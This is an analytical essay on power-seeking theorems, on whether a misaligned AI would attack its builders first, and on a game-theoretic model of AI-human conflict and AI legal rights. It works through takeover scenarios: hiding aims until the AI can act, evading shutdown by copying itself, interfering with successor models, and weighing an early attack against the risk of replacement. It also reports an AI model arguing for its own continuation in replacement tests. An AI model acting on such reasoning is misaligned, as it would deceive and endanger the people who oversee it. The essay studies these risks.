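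The proof works by pairing goals. Suppose the futures an agent can reach by going right include a copy of every future it can reach by going left. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any goal that makes left better into one that makes right better. Each goal that favours left is therefore paired with its own goal that favours right, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left.

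This guarantees only that right gets at least half the votes. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small example from the original paper that is much like the robot's. It also confirmed that the tendency can grow stronger as the environment offers more alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

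Keeping options open can be harmless. The original paper gives the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. For most goals, it is best not to smash the vase straight away, because the robot can break it later but can't unbreak it. The more powerful position is also not always the better one to aim for. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which going north gives an agent more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), yet going north is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

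Real agents see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally, so Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents, and they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

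### The assumption that does the work

The 75% comes from treating the robot's goal as equally likely to favour any of the four end states. The number can be much lower if the builders have some influence over the goal. Suppose they try to make the robot rank being off highest, and they succeed nine times in ten, with the rewards set at random in the remaining cases. Staying on is then best only 7.5% of the time with three rooms, and only about 10% of the time even with a million.

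A robot that always preferred to be off would be useless, so builders want one that works hard and also lets people stop it, which may be harder to achieve. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but think designers may find this hard. The difficulty depends on how training works, which is not part of the model.

Thorstad illustrates this objection with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle these four values would make him a criminal, just as three-quarters keep the robot on. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

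Thorstad thinks a well-trained AI would resemble him more than a random draw would. As an informal test, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, because, as Thorstad points out, a system that wished to disempower people would have little to gain by telling them.

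His other objection is to the method of counting. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms down the corridor, the robot's favourite state is in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. The theorem's reasoning would then imply that builders could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland.

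Nobody expects that to work, because a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. But if 97 similar states should count as roughly one, it isn't clear why the many ways of staying on should each count separately. A defender could answer that an AI's goals will probably concern things like paperclips or profits, which differ greatly between rooms but hardly at all within Dreamland. That seems reasonable to me, but it relies on a claim about what real AIs will want, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

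### An earlier model about resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that gathers resources in a universe divided into regions. The agent gives each region a value that depends on its state, and moves resources around to maximize the total. The paper calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it uses resources but eventually returns more, like building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them.

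An agent that doesn't care about a region will take resources from it whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses and lets the agent do better elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most *c*, it will still take the resources when they increase its utility elsewhere by more than *c*.

The illustration works roughly like a universe of batteries, each charged, drained or ruined. The agent can ruin a charged battery in one region to recharge a drained one in another. Suppose it values each charged battery at 1 in the region where people live and at 3 somewhere else. It loses 1 and gains 3 with every transfer out of the human region, so it keeps going as long as there are drained batteries to recharge.

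Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent in this model would trade and cooperate only while that brought in more than taking the resources "by force or other means". They think even an agent that cared about the human region might rearrange it in ways people would hate.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Each region's value is also an input to the model, and he sees no reason why designers would set the human region's value low. If they set it at 3 and the other region's at 1, the resources flow towards people instead.

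The model has only one agent. People are part of what a region contains, and they can't bargain, flee or switch anything off. If the agent harms them, it does so because their region contains useful resources, and that reason applies equally to the engineers who built the agent and to anyone else.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad's larger complaint is that the theorems support too small a part of the case for danger. He sets out that case in a version by Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070:

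- it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents;
- people will have strong incentives to build them;
- building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
- some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal;
- this will grow until humanity has lost all its power;
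- that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones above it. The idea that most goals favour power is supposed to support two of these claims: that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power over people.

Thorstad asks how strong this idea has to be, and separates three claims about power: Goal Realization (power would be useful), Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue it) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good). Accepting one of these doesn't commit anyone to the next. For example, he wouldn't rob a bank, even though the money would be useful to him.

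Turner and colleagues establish a kind of Goal Pursuit within their model. The rewards in it include everything the agent cares about, so if staying on is the best policy, the agent stays on. But an agent that is powerful in their sense could use that power for anything. Thorstad points out that it might want power to help people, protect whales or just drink green tea. The claim that it would disempower people depends on the conjecture about gathering resources, which Turner and colleagues did not prove.

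The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that an AI might want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare it to a state that seeks power, which doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

### Choices that random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has random desires, and he still doesn't find much danger. He assumes that, before we learn anything about Sia, we expect her to like every possible world equally, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another. In a one-off choice between any two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her more resources.

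With more options or more steps, however, he finds that random desires favour some choices. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources.

He gives the details in a draft he posted in 2023. An act with uncertain results mixes worlds Sia likes with worlds she doesn't, so its value tends to be middling and it is less often her best option. This effect can be small. In one of his examples, Sia's chances of picking each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

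Sia tends to keep her choices open for the same reason as the robot in the corridor. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize every day, and she can either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. If there are four prizes and she has to take one of them, there is a 25% chance that the first is her favourite, so there is a 75% chance that she waits. She has a similar reason to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever of two later outcomes she likes better, whereas if she changes them, she will pick according to her new desires.

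*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this last result. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to do what the goal requires, because by then it no longer has the goal.

An option that gives Sia more choices need not be safer for her. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia is more likely to prefer it if her desires are random.

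These tendencies don't clearly point towards harming people either. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to get rid of them could be very unpredictable, since the result would depend on how they responded. Other agents also force decisions on Sia, so she might have fewer choices to make without them. Gallow adds that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to pick either.

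One reader of the draft objected that most random goals would lead Sia to improve her technology and gather resources early, because both would give her more control later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin this way, but they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which of these opposing tendencies would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing individual plans was the wrong comparison. If Sia has 1,000 possible plans, each equally likely to be her favourite, and 900 of them begin with improving her technology, her favourite will begin that way 90% of the time.

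I think the reader is right that the first move is what matters, and Gallow's result about keeping choices open supports this. His assumption about Sia's desires may also make resources look less useful than they are. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will almost certainly like a world with a million and one, but Gallow treats its feelings about the two worlds as unrelated. Extra resources usually help an agent that wants as much of something as possible, but they may not help one that has an unrelated opinion about every detail of the world.

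Gallow's argument about costs is stronger. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. People have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia's costs are low means assuming something about her desires.

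### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), Nathaniel Sharadin looks for the gap in Bostrom's informal argument instead. On a widely held view, you have an instrumental reason to do something only if it promotes one of your goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. To show that nearly every superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, Bostrom needs to show that acquiring them would promote nearly every goal.

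To show that gaining power promotes most goals, we need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Philosophers have offered accounts based on probability and others based on how well an act fits a goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion and that accepting either one weakens it. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

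Sharadin allows that another account of promotion could rescue the argument. His objection also has less force against the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which don't use the notion of promotion and instead compare the total reward each policy yields.

He points out that philosophers have often used this kind of reasoning to reach cheerful conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argued that people have limited abilities and will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. But an AI that could do everything for itself wouldn't have that reason.

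### A limited defence

Tarsney thinks the idea that most goals favour power is partly right, and he tries to prove it with fewer assumptions. His agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He puts three conditions on a randomly generated goal. Swapping the values of any outcomes must leave the goal just as likely as before, no range of possible goals can have zero probability, and the agent must care about something.

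He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, and another lets the agent choose between A, B and C. If the agent never values two outcomes exactly alike, it prefers B or C to A two-thirds of the time and takes the second path. The rest of the time it likes A best, and since it can get A on either path, it tosses a coin. Overall, it takes the path with more options 5 times out of 6.

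If a position would let the agent do better whatever it wanted, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even run some risk to get there. Tarsney thinks survival often comes close to this. A surviving agent has at least as many options as a destroyed one, since it can still choose to do nothing.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and in those cases Tarsney's results may give no prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first kind, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second kind, which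 gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose in every case.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. With that power it could bring about nearly any outcome, so it would have little reason to care which kind of power it was. Nearly every goal would then favour taking the chance, unless doing so had serious drawbacks or the agent already expected to do very well without it. He thinks the theorems may be of very little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world of many strong competitors, where even the most powerful can't hope for that much power. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he leaves open whether they might dislike seeking power.

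Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would accept any toppings that another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could get the pizza they wanted only if the others couldn't prevent it.

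### Adding a builder to the model

None of these theorems includes a builder. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent avoids the off state by moving to a different state, and the model contains no one who could object. To conclude that the agent would harm its builders, one must also assume that their power is an obstacle to it and that harming them is a better way to deal with that obstacle than the alternatives.

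Now suppose a builder can switch the robot off. The robot might lock the builder out, persuade the builder to leave it on, or copy itself to a machine in another building. If all of these lead to the same three rooms, the number of rooms gives the robot no reason to choose one over another. Hurting the builder might open up a fourth room that the builder would never have let it enter. It might also close off a room where the robot would need the builder to repair it. The robot's choice depends on what the builder can do and is likely to do, and on whether anyone else can switch it off.

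## The claim that the people who write the code would be attacked first

Before an AI company releases a new system, almost nobody outside the company can do anything to it. Its builders can switch it off, retrain it to pursue a different goal, replace it with a newer system, or build a rival. An AI with a goal to protect would have a reason to care about all four.

The builders also have ordinary business reasons to change or delete an AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI is its maker's property, so the company may do either as it likes. If 40% of an AI's goals overlap with its owner's, the owner will want to replace it with one that has an 80% overlap. An employee can pursue odd ambitions at the weekend, but the company owns all of an AI's time, so it loses any computing power the AI uses for its own goal.

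An AI that expected its builders to replace it would usually be right, because AI companies routinely replace their models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models, so the company has to retire some to make room for new ones. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

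### People who built one can build another

The fourth power, the ability to build another AI, would matter even to a superintelligence so strong that nobody could switch it off, retrain it or take its computers away. People alone might be no threat to it, but a second superintelligence could be. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if the first one lets them. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching everybody closely enough to catch each new attempt, especially when people are trying to evade the surveillance.

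The online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, If Anyone Builds It, applies this to the builders. It lists stopping other projects, "as well as the developer that created it", from making powerful AIs that could compete as one of the AI's likely priorities. A rival might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe's resources, which would be a serious loss to an AI that can always use more. Yudkowsky and Soares add that several superintelligences that had agreed to share everything among themselves would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

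If an AI did worry about rivals, its builders would be an obvious source of them. They have the code, the computers and the trained staff, they have already built one such AI, and they are probably working on the next version.

### The pressure to act early

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI might act too soon instead of waiting until it was strong, because it doesn't control when people will finish a competitor.

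Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the timing in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that AIs have a reason to wait, because they will control more of the economy later, but also a reason to hurry, because newer models with different goals may replace them. Greenblatt thought the best reasons to hurry were probably worries about other AIs, impatience, and the chance that people would get better at controlling AIs or become alarmed and respond strongly.

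The threat of replacement could give an AI a reason to use force sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 5% chance of getting its way by force today and would have a 40% chance in a year if it were still running. If there is a 90% chance that its builders will replace it before then, waiting gives it only a 10% × 40% = 4% chance of success, so acting now is slightly better. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it an 8% chance and is the better choice.

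The AI might also get what it wants through its replacement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new model will share its goal, and that such a model would have the same 40% chance of success. With a 90% chance of replacement, this adds 90% × 10% × 40% = 3.6 percentage points to the AI's chance of getting what it wants if it waits. The total is 7.6%, and the AI has no reason to rush.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that a scheming AI could count on its successor. Such an AI is misaligned and acts strategically against its builders while hiding its aims. If it cares about itself in particular, a different model won't share that concern. If training produces goals more or less at random, two misaligned models will probably want different things. The AI could try to influence what its successor wants, but it would have to work in secret and do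 better than its builders, who failed to give it the goal they intended.

According to the same essay, an early schemer would have poor prospects in a fight. The essay is about AIs with at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future, and gives the example of one that would love to seize power but never tries, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. That judgement is only about what these systems could achieve, and the article also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

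An AI in this position has a strong reason to act soon. It could attack its builders, but a deadline is also a good reason to start bargaining.

### Obstacles that can be misled or won over

The people who build an AI can switch it off or retrain it to want something else, but a company that is pleased with its AI won't do either. So an AI can often avoid both by keeping the company pleased.

Yudkowsky and Caplan agreed in 2016 that an AI built to make paperclips would hide its aims until it was nearly certain it would win once it acted openly. An AI planning such a treacherous turn would be most agreeable while its programmers could still stop it.

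Greenblatt described something similar as perhaps the most plausible way for AIs to take over. In his scenario, the AIs secretly make sure they are in control and otherwise do what people ask. Diseases get cured, industry grows, and nearly everyone is relieved that AI turned out well. The AIs do nothing drastic unless people get in their way, which might happen only after the AIs have an enormous advantage, or might never happen. He thought the AIs might act sooner if people became an obstacle sooner.

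Deception works less well against the other two powers. A company may be delighted with its AI and still replace it next year because customers want something better, and a very successful model brings in money to build the next one. The AI would therefore have a reason to interfere with the development of the next model, by slowing it down or influencing its result. The claim about builders is strongest here, but interfering with a project is much less extreme than killing the people who work on it.

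The AI might also make an honest bargain. The Redwood essay proposes that a company could offer a misaligned AI a donation to a foundation, which would spend the money on whatever the AI cared about as long as this did no harm. In return, the AI would reveal how it was misaligned and stop undermining safety research. The builders have a big advantage over a future AI as partners in such a deal because they already exist and the AI can talk to them.

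The main difficulty is trust, as it was when the paperclip maker considered making a promise, but here people could break their word too. The AI would also have to want something that people were able and willing to provide. An AI that wanted only a modest amount of something would be much easier to satisfy than the paperclip maker.

There is a little evidence that a model's behaviour depends on the options it has. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, and turned to behaviour that worried the company when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic has since promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews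 models before retiring them and records their preferences, although it doesn't promise to act on them.

Storing a model instead of deleting it may help with an AI that dislikes the idea of being deleted. It offers much less to an AI with a goal in the outside world, such as making paperclips, because the AI can't pursue that goal while it is in storage. For such an AI, the value of being stored would depend on how likely people were to run it again and what they would let it do.

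### What happens after the first attack

Until an AI does something openly hostile, its builders may not know whether it is misaligned. An attack would reveal to them and everyone else that it is. Greenblatt hopes that if people can force a misaligned AI to either act early or lose its chance, they may catch it while it is still weak, study what it did and use the example to convince others of the danger.

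Salib and Goldstein write that an AI that killed a chief executive for trying to shut it down "would surely face reprisal from a broader coalition of humans". Killing the executive wouldn't remove the original threat either, because the company could appoint a successor with a much better reason to switch the AI off. The law would still treat the AI as company property, and governments would almost certainly help the company recover control of it.

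The AI would avoid the reprisals if nobody traced the attack to it. But the company would still have its code, its computers and the rest of its staff, so the AI would have taken a large risk to reduce the builders' power very little.

Salib and Goldstein argue that others would come to the company's aid, so an AI that attacks has reason to disable everyone who might do so, possibly all of humanity, and to make sure they can't recover. They model the conflict as a game between AIs and people, in which each side therefore has an incentive to attack with everything it has.

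This conclusion is alarming, but it weakens the claim that the builders in particular are in danger. An attack on the builders alone would leave everyone else able to retaliate, so an AI that wanted to prevent reprisals would have to attack everyone, and the builders might die early or late. If the AI had to choose an order, it might well start with whoever could respond most forcefully, which is more likely to be an army than a team of programmers.

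### Needing people to keep the machines running

An AI that killed people would also lose the work they did for it. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if everybody on Earth suddenly died, an AI in something like today's world would probably be doomed as well. Its data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which depends on a few key companies in different parts of the world and a lot of knowledge that engineers learn from one another on the job.

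A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be sure without practising. AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI manufacturing chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. One reader complained that the essay overstates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side. The reader has a point. For example, the AI wouldn't need to make new chips on the first day if it was confident it could make them before the old ones wore out.

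The argument is a stronger reason for an AI to spare power engineers and chip makers than to spare its builders, who don't do most of this work. But an AI also relies on its builders to pay for electricity, fix faults and keep its computers reserved for it. A data centre is expensive to run, so if the company renting it suddenly lost its staff, the owner might give the machines to another customer.

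This restraint may not last. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and grow without human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that such systems would carry on even if a plague killed every human. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she considers such systems plausible within five to ten years.

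An AI that no longer needed its builders would have one less reason to spare them. It would probably also have less reason to fear them, since a population of machines with its own power stations and factories would be hard for one company to switch off. It would still have to worry about a possible rival.

### Removing one group out of five

Soares's argument about rivals is a reason for an AI to attack its builders in particular only if they are the people most likely to build a rival AI. That depends on how many other groups know how to build one.

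Suppose five groups, including the one that built the AI, each have an independent 20% chance of building a rival in a given year. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one rival is about 67%. If the AI destroys the group that built it, the chance that the other four all fail is about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of a rival. The attack would expose the AI as a killer and reduce the chance of a rival by only about eight percentage points.

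Removing the AI's builders has a much larger effect if they are far ahead of the other groups. Suppose they have a 60% chance of building a rival within the year and each of the other four groups has only a 5% chance. The overall chance of a rival is again 67%, but removing the builders reduces it to 19%.

| | Five equal groups | Builders far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' chance of making a rival this year | 20% | 60% |
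| Each other group's chance | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one rival | 67% | 67% |
| Chance after removing the builders | 59% | 19% |

Greenblatt expects something closer to the equal groups, with several companies automating their own research at roughly the same time. In a scenario he often thinks about, the leading company's competitors are about three to nine months behind it. Destroying the leader would then delay the next powerful AI by months, unless the attack also changed what the others did.

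The attack would probably change what the other four groups did, and it could make a rival AI either less or more likely. If fear made them halve their efforts, and each group's chance of building a rival fell from 20% to 10%, the AI would face a 34% chance of a rival instead of 59%. But they would be afraid of the AI that had just killed their colleagues, and would have strong reason to help destroy it. They might also decide that they needed a powerful AI of their own to do so.

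Other companies might already have rival AIs about as capable as the first one, and killing programmers would not stop the ones already running. Greenblatt's first reason for an AI to act early was other AIs. An AI worried about them might sensibly treat its own builders as allies, since the builders also want to beat their competitors.

Soares writes about humanity's ability to build another superintelligence, not just one company's, and in his account the AI solves that problem by killing everybody. One commenter replied that a superintelligence could use very few resources to police people instead. Whether a powerful AI would have to kill people to be safe from them is a separate dispute, but neither side treats the original builders as special for long.

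### The case where the builders would be first

The claim seems most plausible for a single group working in secret. If nobody else knows the AI exists, nobody will retaliate when its builders disappear. If no other group is close to building one, removing the builders would prevent a rival AI for years. The AI would also need a way to keep running without them, and it would have to be unable to fool them or unwilling to bargain. A project could meet all these conditions, but a company with competitors, customers and a government watching it meets very few.

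Once an AI is in use, its operators and the owner of the data centre may also be able to switch it off, and they may not be the people who can retrain it. When researchers gave language models a chance to act against someone who threatened to replace them, that person was an executive at a fictional company using the models, not one of their builders.

The builders are still the first people a misaligned AI would have to deal with, because they test it before anyone else does and have the first chance to notice and correct a problem. But that could give the AI a reason to behave well around them rather than attack them, just as a prisoner planning an escape is usually polite to the guard on her corridor.

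## A game between an AI and its owners, in which each can attack or leave the other alone

Whether an AI is better off attacking its owners or leaving them alone depends partly on what it expects them to do to it, and the owners' choice depends partly on what they expect from the AI. Game theory is the study of choices like this, where each side's best move depends on the other's. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, used it in a June 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article to build what they believe is the first formal model of conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability.

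Their model covers misaligned AIs that have moderate power and can anticipate what others will do. People can switch off a weak AI regardless of what it wants. In *44* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Salib gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to put into storage without anyone fearing that it would fight back. A strong enough AI could defeat people with so little risk to itself that their plans wouldn't matter to it. An AI of moderate power might win or lose a fight, so it has to consider how people will react.

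The owners can legally switch off or retrain such an AI, and they would earn more from one that shared more of their goals. Salib and Goldstein add that the company keeps whatever it gains by shutting the AI down, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone who might side with the company. A company could therefore decide that a risk is worth taking even though the rest of the world would want it to avoid that risk.

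Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. People attack an AI if they shut it down, retrain it or take complete control of it. An AI attacks people if it does anything that would stop them from pursuing their goals, even if it doesn't kill them. Both attacks are meant to be permanent.

"Attack" therefore has a broad meaning here, and it covers a company retiring a misaligned model as a matter of routine. Peace would mean leaving the model running and letting it use some of the world's resources for its own purposes, which no company does now.

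### Why each side attacks

The table shows how much each side gets of what it wants, with the AI's payoff first. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each side, so their exact sizes don't matter.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI expects people to leave it alone, it gets 3,000 by leaving them alone too and 5,000 by attacking, because it can take the resources they would have used. If it expects them to attack, it gets nothing by doing nothing and 1,000 by fighting. Attacking is better in both cases. The same reasoning applies to people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

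This game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners. Both would get short sentences if they both kept quiet, but each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves where neither side could do better by changing only its own move.

The AI would attack even if it were sure that people would leave it alone, because its payoff would be 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for leaving them alone. Threatening to punish it wouldn't deter it, since it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

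### The assumptions behind the result

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because attacking a peaceful opponent is worth more than peace (5,000 against 3,000) and fighting back is worth more than giving in (1,000 against 0). Salib and Goldstein justify these payoffs by assuming that a successful attacker takes nearly everything, that war destroys a lot, and that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Changing one number enough to reverse either comparison produces a different game.

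| | Attack a peaceful opponent | Both keep the peace | Both attack | Keep the peace and suffer an attack | Best reply to peace | Best reply to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Attack | Attack |
| Assurance | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Peace | Attack |
| Chicken | 5,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | 0 | Attack | Give in |

In an assurance game, each side would lose so much by conquering the other that it prefers peace, and its only reason to attack is the fear that the other side will. With these numbers, the AI does better to keep the peace if it is more than two-thirds sure that people will too. Inspections, openness and a record of good behaviour could all help reassure each side.

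Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In this version of the game, war is so ruinous that surrender is better than fighting. The AI attacks if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that people will give in, so each side wants to look as though it would never give in. Fear of being attacked makes a side more likely to attack in an assurance game, but less likely to do so in chicken.

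Salib and Goldstein mention both games briefly. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it often serves as a model of conflict without law and is the hardest of the three games to escape. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but it isn't evidence that people and AIs would be playing it.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that reworks the model, changes the payoffs to reflect how much the two sides depend on each other. When an AI needs people to maintain its data centres and people have grown rich from its work, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,000 to the AI and 2,000 to people, while peace is worth 4,000 to each. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it expects the other to be peaceful. When the two sides depend on each other less, peace is worth 3,500 to each and an attack on peaceful people is worth 4,000 to the AI. People would get only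 3,000 from attacking a peaceful AI, so they would prefer peace. But they can work out that the AI will attack whatever they do, so they attack too, and war starts even though only one side had a reason to attack a peaceful opponent.

The model also treats all of humanity as one player, although the company that owns the AI decides whether to shut it down. The draft essay tries replacing humanity with the company. Early on, the AI relies on the company, so destroying a trusting company is worth 1,500 to it and cooperation is worth 4,000. Later, when the AI can run elsewhere, destroying the company is worth 5,000. These numbers are made up, but it seems right that the AI would gain more from destroying the company once it can run elsewhere.

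AIs count as a single player too. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for the first AI of this kind, because its copies would share a goal and could coordinate. It would be less realistic for several AIs from rival companies, because each AI might worry about the other AIs as much as about people.

Finally, an attack ends the game. If the losing side could rebuild and take revenge, an attacker would have to subtract the resulting damage from its 5,000, and the threat of revenge might be enough to prevent an attack.

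### Why a right not to be shut down would fall short

If AIs attack because they expect people to shut them down, one remedy is a law against doing so. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that stops owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. The owners could still make it work all day for them. They might also give nearly all its computers to a newer model, which would leave the old one intact but with little to run on.

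In the paper's example, an AI that puts up with being exploited gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting people who were exploiting it, so it obeys. People would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they keep exploiting it. Both sides do better than they would in a war, but people's safety depends on treating the AI badly, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

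The arrangement is also fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. In the example, a one-sided attack yields 5,000. If it yielded 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides.

The AI would also have little reason to trust the law. Whatever it gains from the right, people lose, so they would always be tempted to repeal the law. They would be more tempted if the AI was getting stronger every year, because they might prefer to fight it while it was still weaker. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

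### A long series of small sales

They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Corporations already have these rights, and granting them doesn't require deciding whether a corporation has feelings. The three rights support one another. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could take whatever it earned. Anyone could also force it into a contract by threatening to damage it, unless it could sue for the damage.

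The proposal relies on ordinary sales. For example, a company might give an AI computing time in exchange for designing a vaccine. If either side cheated, there would still be courts to hear the case. A contract in which each side promises not to attack would be useless, because if an AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to enforce it.

A sale is itself a small prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1 if there is no sale and 3 if the sale goes through. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller can cheat in the same way. A contract lets the victim sue, after which both end up with 2. Cheating then yields less than the 3 from an honest sale, so both sides trade honestly and rarely need the court.

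Filan asked Salib why a good reputation wouldn't serve the same purpose. Salib answered that reputation works best among people who deal with one another often, and that the law usually supports it. Under current law, an AI company could empty its AI's account whenever it liked, because the money would legally belong to the company.

Three units is very little compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but people and AIs can trade again tomorrow, and they can fight a final war only once. After 1,667 sales each side has 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at this table:

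| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

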